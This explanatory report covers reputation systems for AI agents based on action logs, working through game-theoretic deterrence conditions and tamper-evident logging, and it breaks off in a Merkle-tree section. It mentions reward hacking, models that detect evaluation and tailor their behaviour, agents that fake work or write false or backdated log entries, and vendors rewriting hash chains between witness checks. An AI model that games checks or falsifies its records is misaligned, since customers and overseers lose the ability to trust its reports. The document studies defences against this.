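# Reputation systems among AI agents built on logs of their actions

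## What a reputation built on agent logs is meant to do

A reputation system collects information about how its participants have behaved and shares it with others who are considering dealing with them. Online marketplaces have long run such systems for human buyers and sellers, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups of researchers proposed them for AI agents. In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and dealing with other systems, some of which belong to strangers. Agents can keep detailed logs of their actions, and reputations built on these logs are meant to help them choose reliable partners and to discourage cheating.

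Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent needs 200,000 customer records cleaned, with duplicates merged and dead addresses corrected. It finds another firm's data-cleaning agent, which it has never dealt with, that offers to do the job for a fixed fee. The cleaning agent can do the work, or it can merge a few obvious duplicates and return a mostly untouched file that looks right. The purchasing agent can pay, or it can take the file and withhold payment. Each has to choose before it knows what the other has done, since the retailer will only discover bad addresses weeks later, when parcels start coming back.

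The table gives each side's payoff, the cleaning agent's first.

| | Purchasing agent pays | Purchasing agent withholds payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning agent does the work | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Cleaning agent fakes the work | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma and label the four payoffs T (the temptation to cheat an honest partner, here 5), R (the reward for mutual honesty, 3), P (the punishment when both cheat, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). The units are arbitrary, but the payoffs must be in the order T > R > P > S. When both agents cheat, each gets 1 rather than 0 because it has kept its money or saved itself the work.

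The cleaning agent gets more points by faking the job whether or not the purchasing agent pays. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the fee arrives, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. The purchasing agent has the same payoffs for withholding the fee. If each considers only its own payoff from this one meeting, both cheat and get a total of 2 points, instead of the 6 they would have got by dealing honestly.

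Taking turns doesn't help. If the cleaning agent delivers first, the purchasing agent already has its file and gains by keeping the money. The cleaning agent can foresee this, so it fakes the job. If the purchasing agent pays first, the cleaning agent is the one tempted to cheat. *Computational Models of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, 2002) describes the same temptation in a human seller who already has the buyer's money. It begins with David Hume's two farmers, who both lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a day's help.

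Contracts, courts and escrow (a third party holds the money until delivery) can get people out of this trap, but they are slow, they work badly across borders, and no firm will sue over a job worth a few dollars. Parties who expect to keep dealing with each other have a cheaper remedy. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) points out that each party learns what the other is like from its past conduct, and holds back from cheating because the other can retaliate later. Strangers have no shared history and don't expect to meet again, so they are tempted to "hit and run". A reputation system is meant to make up for both by letting them learn about each other's dealings with other parties. The retailer may never hire this cleaning agent again, but the agent's next forty customers can find out how the retailer fared. This is called indirect reciprocity, in which third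 parties who know of an act of cooperation repay it, even if the recipient doesn't.

Reputation informs customers, who can avoid bad suppliers, and sanctions suppliers, who lose trade if they cheat. One effect can occur without the other. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) limits the purpose of a trust model to telling good agents from bad, as opposed to making them behave well. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) called the incentive for good behaviour a "natural side effect" of letting parties rate each other. To inform customers, reputation only needs past conduct to predict future conduct. A cleaning agent that skips half its records because of a software fault will probably skip them again, so a warning is useful to customers even though no threat could influence the fault. To work as a sanction, reputation also needs somebody who foresees the lost trade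 and can change what the agent does.

That somebody is often the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts (here the retailer and the data-cleaning firm). An agent may cheat because its principal told it to, or without being told. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand tasks to one another, lists reward hacking among the risks of delegation. In reward hacking, a system exploits a loophole in the measure used to score it. If the firm trained its cleaning agent to produce files that pass a format check, the agent may have learned to pass the check without cleaning the data properly, which cheats the customer even if the firm never intended it.

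### Reputation and its neighbours

An action log is a time-ordered record of what an agent did, with the inputs, tool calls and results needed to check it. For the cleaning job, it would contain the original file, every query the agent sent to an address directory, every answer, and every change the agent made. A customer who saw only forty directory queries for 200,000 records would suspect that the agent hadn't looked up most of the addresses, which they might not notice from the returned file alone.

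Reputation is what others believe an agent will do, based on reports or records of what it has done. Tomašev and colleagues use the word for the public, verifiable history itself, while Mui uses it for one agent's perception of another's intentions and norms. Mui's usage works better here because people can form a wrong belief from an accurate log, so it helps to have separate words for the belief and the log.

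Trust is the purchasing agent's own readiness to rely on the cleaning agent for this particular job. In the DeepMind proposal, it is a private threshold that shifts with the stakes, so even an agent with an excellent reputation may not meet it. The retailer might send such an agent a mailing list but not the payroll. Private experience also affects trust, usually more than public opinion does. Jøsang (2009) illustrates this in lecture slides with two sensible statements, one about trusting someone because of a good reputation and one about trusting someone despite a bad one.

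An agent's trustworthiness is how it will actually behave. Nobody can observe this in advance, so reputation is an estimate of it, and the estimate is less reliable for agents built on language models than for ordinary software. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) give the example of a system asked to book flights to a conference. It may choose a sensible itinerary once, and the next time pick a return flight on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. They conclude that past results are no guarantee of future ones. This seems right about any single job, but a record of a thousand jobs is still useful because it gives a failure rate that customers can compare across agents.

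Identity verification would tell the purchasing agent who is responsible for its supplier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term identity binding for authenticating a legal identity, such as a company's, and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate and a registry link a car to its driver. The retailer would then know whom to pursue for its money, but not whether earlier customers got their addresses corrected. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) makes the same distinction about the certificates that browsers check, which authenticate a web domain but do not show how its owner behaves.

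Certification is closer to reputation, and easier to confuse with it. Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which someone makes, verifies and if necessary revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can reach, what data it collects and how much autonomy it has. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, favours this general approach. He doubts that anyone can build filters good enough to catch harmful agent software, and would rather have public institutions vet the firms behind it, including their privacy policies and security methods, and list those that pass. A certificate could assure the purchasing agent that its supplier has access to an address directory, but the purchasing agent would need the log to check whether the supplier consulted the directory on its last twenty jobs. Certifiers can test behaviour too, but good conduct is easier to fake in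 a test than on real jobs with fees at stake. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated and tailored their behaviour to the evaluation.

Reputation is one of several bases for trust between agents and does not replace the others. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity bind together its operator, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) reports a classification by Hu and Rong that lists six categories of trust between agents, including reputation, proof, stake and constraint.

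### Where the idea comes from

Before the internet, according to Resnick and colleagues, vendors supplied references, Better Business Bureaus tallied complaints, and people shared gossip. eBay made this kind of feedback systematic. After each sale on the auction site, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1, and the site showed a running total beside each participant's screen name. A buyer might never meet the same seller twice, but each buyer's rating added to a history that the next buyer could use. Without such a history, buyers will not pay full price for goods of unknown quality, and good sellers leave rather than accept less, a problem economists call the market for lemons. Studies of eBay auctions in coins and computer chips found that sellers with strong ratings could charge a premium.

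Resnick and colleagues wrote in 2000 that reputation systems relying on user feedback "shouldn't work in theory". Users gain nothing by filling in the form, and a buyer who complains risks a bad rating in return, so moderate discontent goes unreported. Yet the systems appeared to work reasonably well. Resnick and colleagues also remarked in passing that when dealings run through computers, software can automatically capture some facts about performance, such as how long an expert took to answer a question. This is the main reason to base agents' reputations on logs, since all of an agent's conduct runs through computers and logging it doesn't require customers to spend time on feedback or risk retaliation.

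Computer scientists were meanwhile building trust into software agents. According to Mui, Stephen Marsh was among the first to do so. His 1994 model represented trust as a number between −1 and +1 and left out reputation. Models from around 2000 added reputation, and some inferred a stranger's reputation from the ratings given by an agent's acquaintances, weighted by the acquaintances' own reputations. Mui's own model estimated reputation from the share of past encounters in which an agent had cooperated. Its agents could only cooperate or defect, and the model took as given which they had done, but a real cleaning job doesn't come labeled as one or the other.

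Most agents built on language models lacked even this much. Dignum and Dignum observed in late 2025 that most such systems keep no lasting memory of how a partner performed, and their comparison with older multi-agent research marked trust and reputation as absent. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) identifies the question that each of five protocols addresses. Only ERC-8004, a draft standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, concerns which agents deserve trust. The Model Context Protocol covers what an agent can do, and Agent2Agent covers which agent should handle a task.

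Tomašev and colleagues have made the fullest recent proposal. In one version, a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards records whether each finished task succeeded, how much time and computing resources it used, whether the agent met its deadlines and constraints, and how the customer judged the result. Agents with low reputations would work under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while those with high reputations would face little interference, so a good reputation would be worth money. Research has continued with *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, which appeared in September 2026.

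### The argument and its five conditions

Behind all these proposals is one argument. If the cleaning agent fakes the job, it will lose future business, and so it has a reason not to. That follows only under certain conditions:

1. Faithful record. What the cleaning agent did enters a log, with nothing important missing and nothing altered afterwards.
2. Correct reading. Whoever consults the log can tell a faked job from an honest one that went badly, and can tell which agent was at fault.
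3. A lasting and costly name. The bad mark attaches to a name that the cleaning agent keeps, or can drop only at a price.
4. Honest pooling. Customers share what they found, and interested parties cannot swamp their reports with invented ones.
5. Agents that act on the result. Purchasing agents look up the record and avoid bad names, and whoever controls the cleaning agent's conduct expects them to.

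Resnick and colleagues listed fewer requirements for online markets: participants who remain in the market, feedback that someone captures and distributes, and customers who use it. They did not list correct interpretation as a separate requirement. On eBay, the buyer opened the parcel and judged the transaction. Interpretation becomes a separate problem when the record is a log of several thousand tool calls, some of them made by other agents further down a chain of subcontractors.

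The conclusion depends on all five. If the cleaning agent writes its own log and can invent the directory queries, customers have no reliable record to read. If the log is reliable but the reader blames the returned parcels on an outdated directory, the fraud earns no bad marks. Giving bad marks to an honest cleaner is just as harmful, because it then has less to gain from honesty. A firm that can register a new agent in a minute can abandon the name that carries its bad marks. Fifty fake customers can leave enough praise to hide one true complaint. And if purchasing agents choose on price alone, even a perfect record won't bring a cleaner more work.

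A retailer that always returns to the same cleaner does not need pooling or a reputation system, because it can rely on its own repeated dealings with that cleaner. Reputation still has a lesser use when part of the fifth condition fails and suppliers do not look ahead. It can help customers avoid bad suppliers, but it will not make suppliers behave better.

Each condition holds only to some degree, and the shortfalls compound. If each of the first four conditions held independently in nine cases out of ten, a faked job would lead to a mark that reaches the next customer about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). eBay's early record suggests that a system can be useful despite such shortfalls. How large they can be depends on what is at stake. When the customer pays, the cleaning agent gains 2 points more by faking the job than by doing it, so reputation deters the fraud only if the business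 the agent can expect to lose is worth more than 2 points.

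## When a bad reputation costs more than cheating gains

Game theory has a standard way to calculate how much future business an agent stands to lose by cheating in a repeated game. *Reputation in Multi Agent Systems and the Incentives to Provide Feedback* (Heitz and König, 2009) describes reputation mechanisms as turning one-off dealings between software agents into repeated ones, so the calculation suits them.

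### The deterrence condition

Suppose the cleaning agent meets a new customer in every round and cares only about its own payoff. Customers consult a public record that lists each supplier's name as clean or marked, and they pay only suppliers with clean names. A mark is permanent, and the agent cannot escape it by returning under a new name. Once marked, the agent has no reason to do any work, so it earns P (1 point) in every later round.

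The detection rate, d, is the probability that a breach leads to a bad mark. The false-mark rate, ε, is the probability that an honest agent receives a bad mark in a given round, for example because the address directory was out of date and the customer blamed the cleaner. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At δ = 0.6, a point in the next round counts as 0.6 now, and a point in the round after that as 0.36. A low δ can mean that the agent is impatient or that it may not be around for the next round.

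Let G be the total discounted value of a clean name to an agent that always works honestly, and M the value of a marked name. Then

M = P + δM

G = R + δ[(1 − ε)G + εM]

The second line says that an honest agent earns R now and keeps its clean name with probability 1 − ε. Subtracting the first line from the second gives G − M = (R − P) + δ(1 − ε)(G − M), and therefore

G − M = (R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − ε))

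This is what the agent loses when it loses its clean name. A breach brings in an extra T − R at once and raises the probability of a mark from ε to d. The loss starts one round later, so δ reduces it. The agent does best to stay honest if

T − R ≤ δ(d − ε)(R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − ε))

The right-hand side is the expected loss from one breach. Checking a single breach is enough because an agent that escapes a mark is in the same position as before, so if one breach brings no net gain, repeated breaches won't either.

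The purchasing agent has the same payoffs and the same temptation, so the same condition can keep it paying. For this to work, the agent needs its own record, which must not count refusing to pay a marked supplier as a breach.

When the record includes every breach and has no errors (d = 1, ε = 0), the right-hand side becomes δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). This gives the standard condition in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the game theory. In the cleaning example, it holds for any δ of at least 0.5. Wolitzky points out that the condition doesn't depend on the number of participants, so under perfect information a large market is no harder to police than a small one. But he considers perfect information an extreme assumption for a large group.

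Records of real jobs will miss some frauds and make some honest suppliers look dishonest. The table shows how much these errors matter when the gain from cheating is 2.

| δ | ε | Value of a clean name | Expected loss from a breach, d = 0.5 | Expected loss from a breach, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 4.65 | 1.26 | 2.37 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 40 | 19 | 34.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20.5 | 8.8 | 16.6 |

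In the second row, if half of all frauds lead to a mark, cheating gains the agent 2 points and loses it an expected 1.26, so it cheats. If nine in ten frauds lead to a mark, the expected loss rises to 2.37 points, more than the gain, so the agent does the work. It switches at a detection rate of about 0.77. Its payoffs and patience are the same in both cases, so better detection alone can make an impatient agent honest.

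A patient agent (δ = 0.95) is much easier to deter, and a detection rate of about 15% would be enough even with false marks. But a 5% false-mark rate roughly halves the value of a clean record for the patient agent, from 40 to 20.5, while reducing it by only 7% for the impatient one. The patient agent gives more weight to future rounds, and it risks an undeserved mark in each of them.

False marks also weaken deterrence by reducing the term d − ε. If honest suppliers get marked as often as cheats, the marks give suppliers no reason to be honest. Stricter judging can therefore weaken deterrence. Suppose that at δ = 0.6 a more suspicious reader of the logs raises the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.95, but also raises the false-mark rate from 0.05 to 0.15. The expected loss from cheating falls from 2.37 to 1.96, which is below the gain from cheating.

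Even when the condition holds, honesty is only one possible outcome. If every purchasing agent expects a fake and withholds payment from everybody, the cleaning agent's best reply is to fake the work, so mutual cheating is also an equilibrium. According to the folk theorem in game theory, a repeated game can settle into almost any pattern that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it, provided the players are patient enough and observe one another well enough. Mutual honesty is one such pattern in the cleaning example. Something has to lead everyone to expect honesty rather than cheating, which Wolitzky, borrowing a phrase from Bowles and Gintis, calls the problem of the "missing choreographer".

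The derivation also holds only if somebody cares about the payoffs. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that agents built on language models do. They list sensitivity to sanctions among eight preconditions for reputation, and argue that punishment cannot deter an agent that does not experience damage to its reputation as a loss. The objection is weaker when the agent's principal loses the fees and can retrain or replace the agent. Experiments are needed to find out how the agents themselves respond.

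### Permanent exclusion and forgiveness

At a false-mark rate of 5%, an honest supplier has a better than even chance of being permanently excluded within 14 jobs (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). Eventually, every honest supplier will be excluded. With δ = 0.95, false marks reduce the total value of an honest career from 60 points to 40.5.

Forgiveness can recover much of this. If a mark lapses with probability f in each round, then by the same derivation a clean name is worth (R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − ε − f)). With f = 0.1, exclusion lasts ten rounds on average, and a clean name is worth 10.4 to the patient agent instead of 20.5. Even at a detection rate of 0.5, the expected loss from a breach is 4.4 points, more than twice the gain. The value of an honest career rises to 50.1. An average exclusion of only three rounds would still deter this agent.

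There is much less room for forgiveness with the impatient agent. At δ = 0.6 and d = 0.9, a 10% chance of forgiveness per round lowers the expected loss from 2.37 to 2.08, which is barely enough to deter cheating. A 20% chance lowers it to 1.85, which is too little. Permanent exclusion is therefore hard to justify for suppliers with a long future in the market. It is easiest to justify for agents with little future business to lose, because even a small chance of forgiveness can make cheating worthwhile for them.

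Models from evolutionary biology contain the same trade-off. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives when cooperation is stable in a large population whose members sometimes receive the wrong reputation. The cost of cooperating must be less than the value of a good reputation multiplied by the amount that cooperating raises the chance of getting one. The paper finds that "sticky" norms, under which a bad reputation takes longer to repair, make a good reputation more valuable. Yet the "leading eight", the most studied norms in this field, all let a bad player restore its reputation by cooperating with a good player. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* notes that tit-for-tat between two parties also does better with some generosity towards occasional mistakes.

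A reputation system can also forgive agents by discarding old reports. In *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, Jurca and Faltings designed a reputation service for software agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, and kept only a fixed number of the most recent reports on each agent. They cite a proof that unlimited monitoring cannot induce cooperation where mistakes can occur. For example, if marks are permanent, there are eventually no clean suppliers left to hire. Jurca and Faltings also left out older reports because a survey of research on eBay had concluded that only recent ratings influence buyers.

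### Enforcement among strangers

All of this assumes a record that everyone can read. Without one, only the customer who received the faked file knows it was faked, and that customer may never meet the cleaning agent again. Economists have asked whether a community of strangers could still keep its members honest.

In theory, agents could stay honest even without reputations. Wolitzky describes a result by Kandori in which each player knows only what has happened in its own dealings and cannot recognise its partners. Under a strategy called contagion, everyone starts out honest, and anyone who meets a cheat begins to cheat too. A single faked job makes one customer cheat its next partner, who cheats another, until the cheating reaches the agent that started it. If players are patient enough, this prospect keeps them all honest. The patience required rises only slowly with the size of the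 population, because the number of cheats grows exponentially at first.

It is also a risky way to run a market, since one honest mistake could set off the collapse. Ellison (1994) partly fixed this by having players occasionally restart cooperation in response to a public random signal, which lets the scheme tolerate a small rate of error. Wolitzky notes that the fix works for a population of fixed size, but not when the population grows while the error rate stays the same.

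A few players who always cheat do more damage than random errors. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that if each member of an anonymous population has some fixed chance, however small, of being such a player, then in a large enough population almost everyone cheats, no matter how patient they are. Roughly, a large population already contains a number of these cheats, and one more barely changes how everyone else behaves, so an opportunist can imitate them with almost no consequences. This seems a realistic worry for software agents, because a faulty agent can repeat the same breach on every job.

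Recognising partners deters cheating only between pairs that meet often. In a market of 10,000 suppliers, a purchasing agent that hires one supplier per round needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to observe each one once, and by then any punishment comes too late to matter. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that communication can restore cooperation. If partners share their opinions of everyone else in the market before they deal, the amount of information exchanged at each meeting grows with the population.

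A reputation registry does the same job centrally. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) also proved a folk theorem that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate the threat of exclusion with small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, and contagion with large groups that have little information. Accurate labels would let a large market rely on exclusion, which punishes the cheat without disrupting everyone else's dealings.

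### How many customers have to know

A label only works on customers who have seen it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how widely reputations must be known. In their model, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Helping raises the donor's score by one and refusing lowers it by one. Donors help recipients whose scores are high enough, and the recipient need never return the favour. Cooperation requires

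q > c/b

where q is the probability that a player knows its partner's reputation. If help costs a tenth of what it is worth to the recipient, partners need to know each other's reputations more than one time in ten. If it costs half, they need to know more than half the time.

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes in the five rules governing the evolution of cooperation* extends this to the prisoner's dilemma in its payoff table for indirect reciprocity. Suppose customers pay unless they know that a supplier cheats. If a fraction q of customers know, a cheat earns P from them and T from the rest, an average of (1 − q)T + qP. An honest supplier earns R, so honesty does better if q > (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is 0.5 in the cleaning example and c/b in Nowak and Sigmund's.

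The deterrence condition assumed that every customer checks the record. If only a share q do, a marked agent earns (1 − q)T + qP per round instead of P, and the penalty shrinks. If one customer in ten doesn't check, a marked agent earns 1.4 points a round instead of 1. For the impatient agent at d = 0.9, the expected loss then falls from 2.37 to 1.90, which is too small to deter cheating. Deterring this agent takes a q of at least 0.92. At q = 0.5 a marked agent earns as much as an honest one, so no amount of patience or detection can deter cheating.

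Hu and colleagues state the threshold, q > c/b, as an "if and only if" condition, while Nowak and Sigmund call it a necessary condition. The difference matters because the impatient agent still cheats when q is 0.9, far above its threshold of 0.5.

Cooperation based on reputation can also break down after it has taken hold, as it did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. These began with 100 players who followed a random mix of strategies. Each player had on average 2.5 encounters per generation. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1, and strategies with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone whose score was zero or higher. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, cooperation no longer lasted. Players who checked scores drove out the cheats, then lost ground to players who helped everyone, whom new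 cheats exploited. This cycle repeated endlessly, though cooperation was more robust when cheats tried to invade more often. Something similar could happen in a market where fraud has become rare, since purchasing agents that skip the record would do as well as those that check it.

### The last round

Suppose the data-cleaning firm has announced that it will retire its agent after ten jobs. A bad mark on the tenth job can't lose the agent any future work, so it will fake that job. Knowing this, the tenth customer will withhold payment whatever the record shows. But then a clean record won't help the agent after the ninth job, so it will fake the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, note that the cooperation people expect to see in the early rounds of such a game is inconsistent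 with equilibrium.

One standard reply is that most dealings have no known last round. If there is always some chance of another job, the argument has no last job to start from, and the uncertainty becomes part of δ. An agent that gives the next job a weight of 0.95, but has a one-in-three chance of retirement after each job, has an effective δ of about 0.63. At a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-mark rate of 5%, its expected loss from cheating is about 1.4 points, which is too little to deter it, although a patient agent that did not expect to retire would have been honest. An uncertain end therefore prevents the unravelling, but it keeps an agent honest only if the agent expects enough future business.

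When a customer knows which job will be an agent's last, it can ask for a deposit and keep it if that job turns out to be a fake. With d = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, a deposit of about 2.4 points is enough (2/0.85), ignoring any delay in returning it. The firm may also expect to outlive its agent, and if marks attach to the firm's name, a mark from the agent's last job can still affect the firm's later jobs.

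Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson gave another answer in 1982, which relies on customers being unsure what kind of supplier they face. Suppose some cleaning agents do honest work whatever the incentives, and others are opportunists. Two jobs remain, customers pay in advance, both sides get 1 point if there is no deal, and the record catches every breach. The last customer gets 3 points from honest work and 0 from a fake, so it will hire an agent if it believes the chance that the agent is the honest kind is more than one in three. An opportunist with a clean record can therefore get 5 points by faking the last job, while one caught cheating earlier isn't hired and gets 1. Faking the second-to-last job would gain the opportunist 2 points but lose it 4δ, which is 2.4 at δ = 0.6. It therefore does that job honestly and fakes the last one.

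### Why reputations fade

In this last reply, reputation means customers' belief about which kind of agent they are dealing with. The example works only if the record catches every breach. Cripps and colleagues proved in a 2004 *Econometrica* article that such a reputation cannot last when the record is imperfect.

Suppose customers are 99% sure that a cleaning agent is honest, and think an opportunist in its position would fake one job in fifty. A faked job gets a bad mark 90% of the time, and an honestly done job gets one by mistake 5% of the time. An honest agent then gets bad marks on 5% of its jobs, and an opportunist on 6.7%. Customers will attribute a single bad mark mostly to error, so their confidence falls only from 99% to 98.7%. Because one fraud barely damages the opportunist's reputation, it will keep cheating. Over many jobs, the extra bad marks add up and customers learn that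 the agent is an opportunist.

Cripps and colleagues prove this in general. If customers stayed unsure forever, honest agents and opportunists would have to produce indistinguishable records. Customers would then treat the agent as honest whatever the next mark was, and an opportunist would take advantage of that, which would make its record different from an honest agent's. So in every equilibrium, customers eventually learn that an opportunist is one. The theorem applies when a long-lived player faces a succession of one-off customers and honest behaviour is not already in the player's short-term interest. A reputation can last if the record shows every breach, because a single fraud would then identify the opportunist.

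The theorem does not rule out deterrence by permanent marks, the starting point of the deterrence condition. Such marks deter because customers shun marked names, even if everybody knows that the agent is an opportunist. Cripps and colleagues give an example in which the long-lived player gets 2 when it behaves well and customers trust it, 3 when it exploits their trust, and 1 without trust. While customers remain unsure of its type, a patient player can count on close to 2 in every equilibrium. Once they know its type, the best it can get is 2 − ε/(d − ε), where d is the detection rate and ε the false-mark rate, as for the cleaning agent. With a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-mark rate of 5%, that is 1.94, so the loss can be small if the record is accurate. But the player could also end up with as little as 1. A good outcome is no longer assured, and again depends on a shared expectation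 that customers will pay clean suppliers and shun marked ones.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty. Several economists have assumed that a player's type changes at random over time, so customers never become certain and always have a reason to look at the latest results. Agents built on language models may come close to this without special design, since their operators can change the model or its instructions between jobs. Keeping only recent reports, as Jurca and Faltings do, probably also helps, because a new report always counts for a twentieth of a 20-report window but only a thousandth of an unlimited record after a thousand jobs.

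## How an agent's actions are recorded so that others can believe the record

The deterrence condition takes the detection rate as given, but customers cannot detect a fraud that leaves no trace in any record they can believe. If one faked job in four leaves no such trace, the detection rate cannot exceed 0.75, however carefully customers read the records. That is too low for the impatient cleaning agent, which needs a detection rate of about 0.77 to stay honest when 5% of honest jobs receive a false mark.

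The cleaning agent and the firm that runs it are best placed to record the work, but they also gain the most from a false record. Figuera (2026) observes in *Notarized Agents* that commercial products for monitoring agents all collect their data from the agent, the software it runs on, or a relay its operator controls. If the agent malfunctions, the same faulty code may be writing the log. If the firm wants to deceive customers, it can edit the log before they see it.

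### What an entry has to contain

Customers were not present when the agent did the work, so each entry has to record who acted, for whom, with what permission, on what input and with what result. The table shows three consecutive entries that the cleaning agent might write at the start of the retailer's job. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, links each entry to the one before.

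| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 09:00:04 | 3 March, 09:02:17 | 3 March, 09:02:18 |
| Agent and version | cleaner-7, version 2.4 | cleaner-7, version 2.4 | cleaner-7, version 2.4 |
| Model and settings | Model M, instructions 12 | Model M, instructions 12 | Model M, instructions 12 |
| Principal | Data-cleaning firm | Data-cleaning firm | Data-cleaning firm |
| Authority | Order 8841, signed by the retailer | Order 8841, directory licence 512 | Order 8841 |
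| Action or tool call | Accept the job | Look up an address in the directory | Edit record 1,042 |
| Input | File of 200,000 records | 14 Mill Lane | Record 1,042 and the directory's answer |
| Result | Job accepted | Customer moved to 9 Station Road | Address changed to 9 Station Road |
| Previous hash | None | h₁ | h₂ |
| Signature | Cleaning agent | Cleaning agent | Cleaning agent |

Proposed log formats differ in what they require. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) lists twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's name and version, the type of action, its outcome and the previous hash. The model's name and the signature are optional, and the principal's name isn't required, so a log could meet the minimum without showing a customer whom to hold responsible. The sample entries in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026)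 include the principal and the chain of parties who passed the task on. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Three agents handled the booking, and without linked records the user can't tell which one was at fault.

An entry also needs the details that determined the action's effect. The retailer could not tell from "Queried the directory, success" which address the agent looked up. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds this gap in a draft standard for authorizing agents. The standard's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

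The authority row can mislead even when the agent fills it in as instructed. In a teaching example of Zhao's, a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails an attachment to a press address after somebody confirms the message in the agent's own chat window, and the agent logs the confirmation. But the firm's policy requires a separate authorization server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and the server has no record of one. The log is therefore evidence only that the agent's own interface registered a confirmation. In the cleaning job, by contrast, entry 1 cites an order that the retailer signed, so a reader can check the claim with somebody other than the agent.

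*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance guides call for each record to be created at the time of the event, not reconstructed when the job is finished. Sharif's draft is stricter about actions that a policy blocks or refers to a human. The agent must log these before the action would have run, because a log written later can't show that any check took place. An agent that keeps its own log could still backdate such an entry, so the draft allows for a stamp from an outside timestamping authority. The stamp proves that the entry existed by the stamped time, but not that the events in it happened.

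### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody can change or remove entries unnoticed. It is complete if everything that should have been logged was logged, and true if the events in it happened as described. A log can have one of these properties without the others. If the cleaning agent writes down a directory query it never made, and nobody changes the entry afterwards, the log has integrity but is false. If the agent records 200,000 genuine queries but not that it also sold the retailer's file to a competitor, every entry is true but the log is incomplete.

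Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded), and Zhao cites an international auditing standard that does so. Most of the cryptography proposed for agent logs deals with integrity (whether the log has been altered), and even that is rare in existing systems. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades integrity in four levels. The lowest is a log that anyone with access can alter undetected. The next three are logs that only accept additions, logs whose entries are linked by hashes, and logs that also carry digital signatures. Only two of the approaches it surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

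### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's draft, gives 64 characters. Changing one letter of the input produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers an entry together with the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

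h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose the firm later changes entry 2 so that the directory seems to have confirmed the old address. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the h₂ computed from the altered entry doesn't match the h₂ stored in entry 3.

The firm can hide the break by recomputing h₂, h₃ and every later hash, which takes very little time. Signatures don't prevent this, because the firm holds the agent's signing key and can sign the new version. Others can detect the rewrite only if somebody outside the firm has kept one of the old hashes.

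*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package in which a vendor can delete a day of embarrassing entries and recompute the hash chain, leaving the file consistent. To make such deletions detectable, a witness outside the vendor's control periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. A vendor that later deletes any of those entries can't reproduce both values. But if the witness collects the values once an hour, the vendor can still rewrite anything logged since the last collection. If an agent fakes a job in ten minutes, the vendor could alter its log before the next collection.

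### Merkle trees

Proving a single entry with a hash chain is slow and exposes other customers' jobs. To show that entry 2 belongs to a log of a million entries, the firm would have to hand over all the later entries so that the reader could recompute the latest hash.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing entries in pairs. With four entries, the firm first computes a hash for each:

a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)

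It then combines them:

p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d), root = H(p, q)

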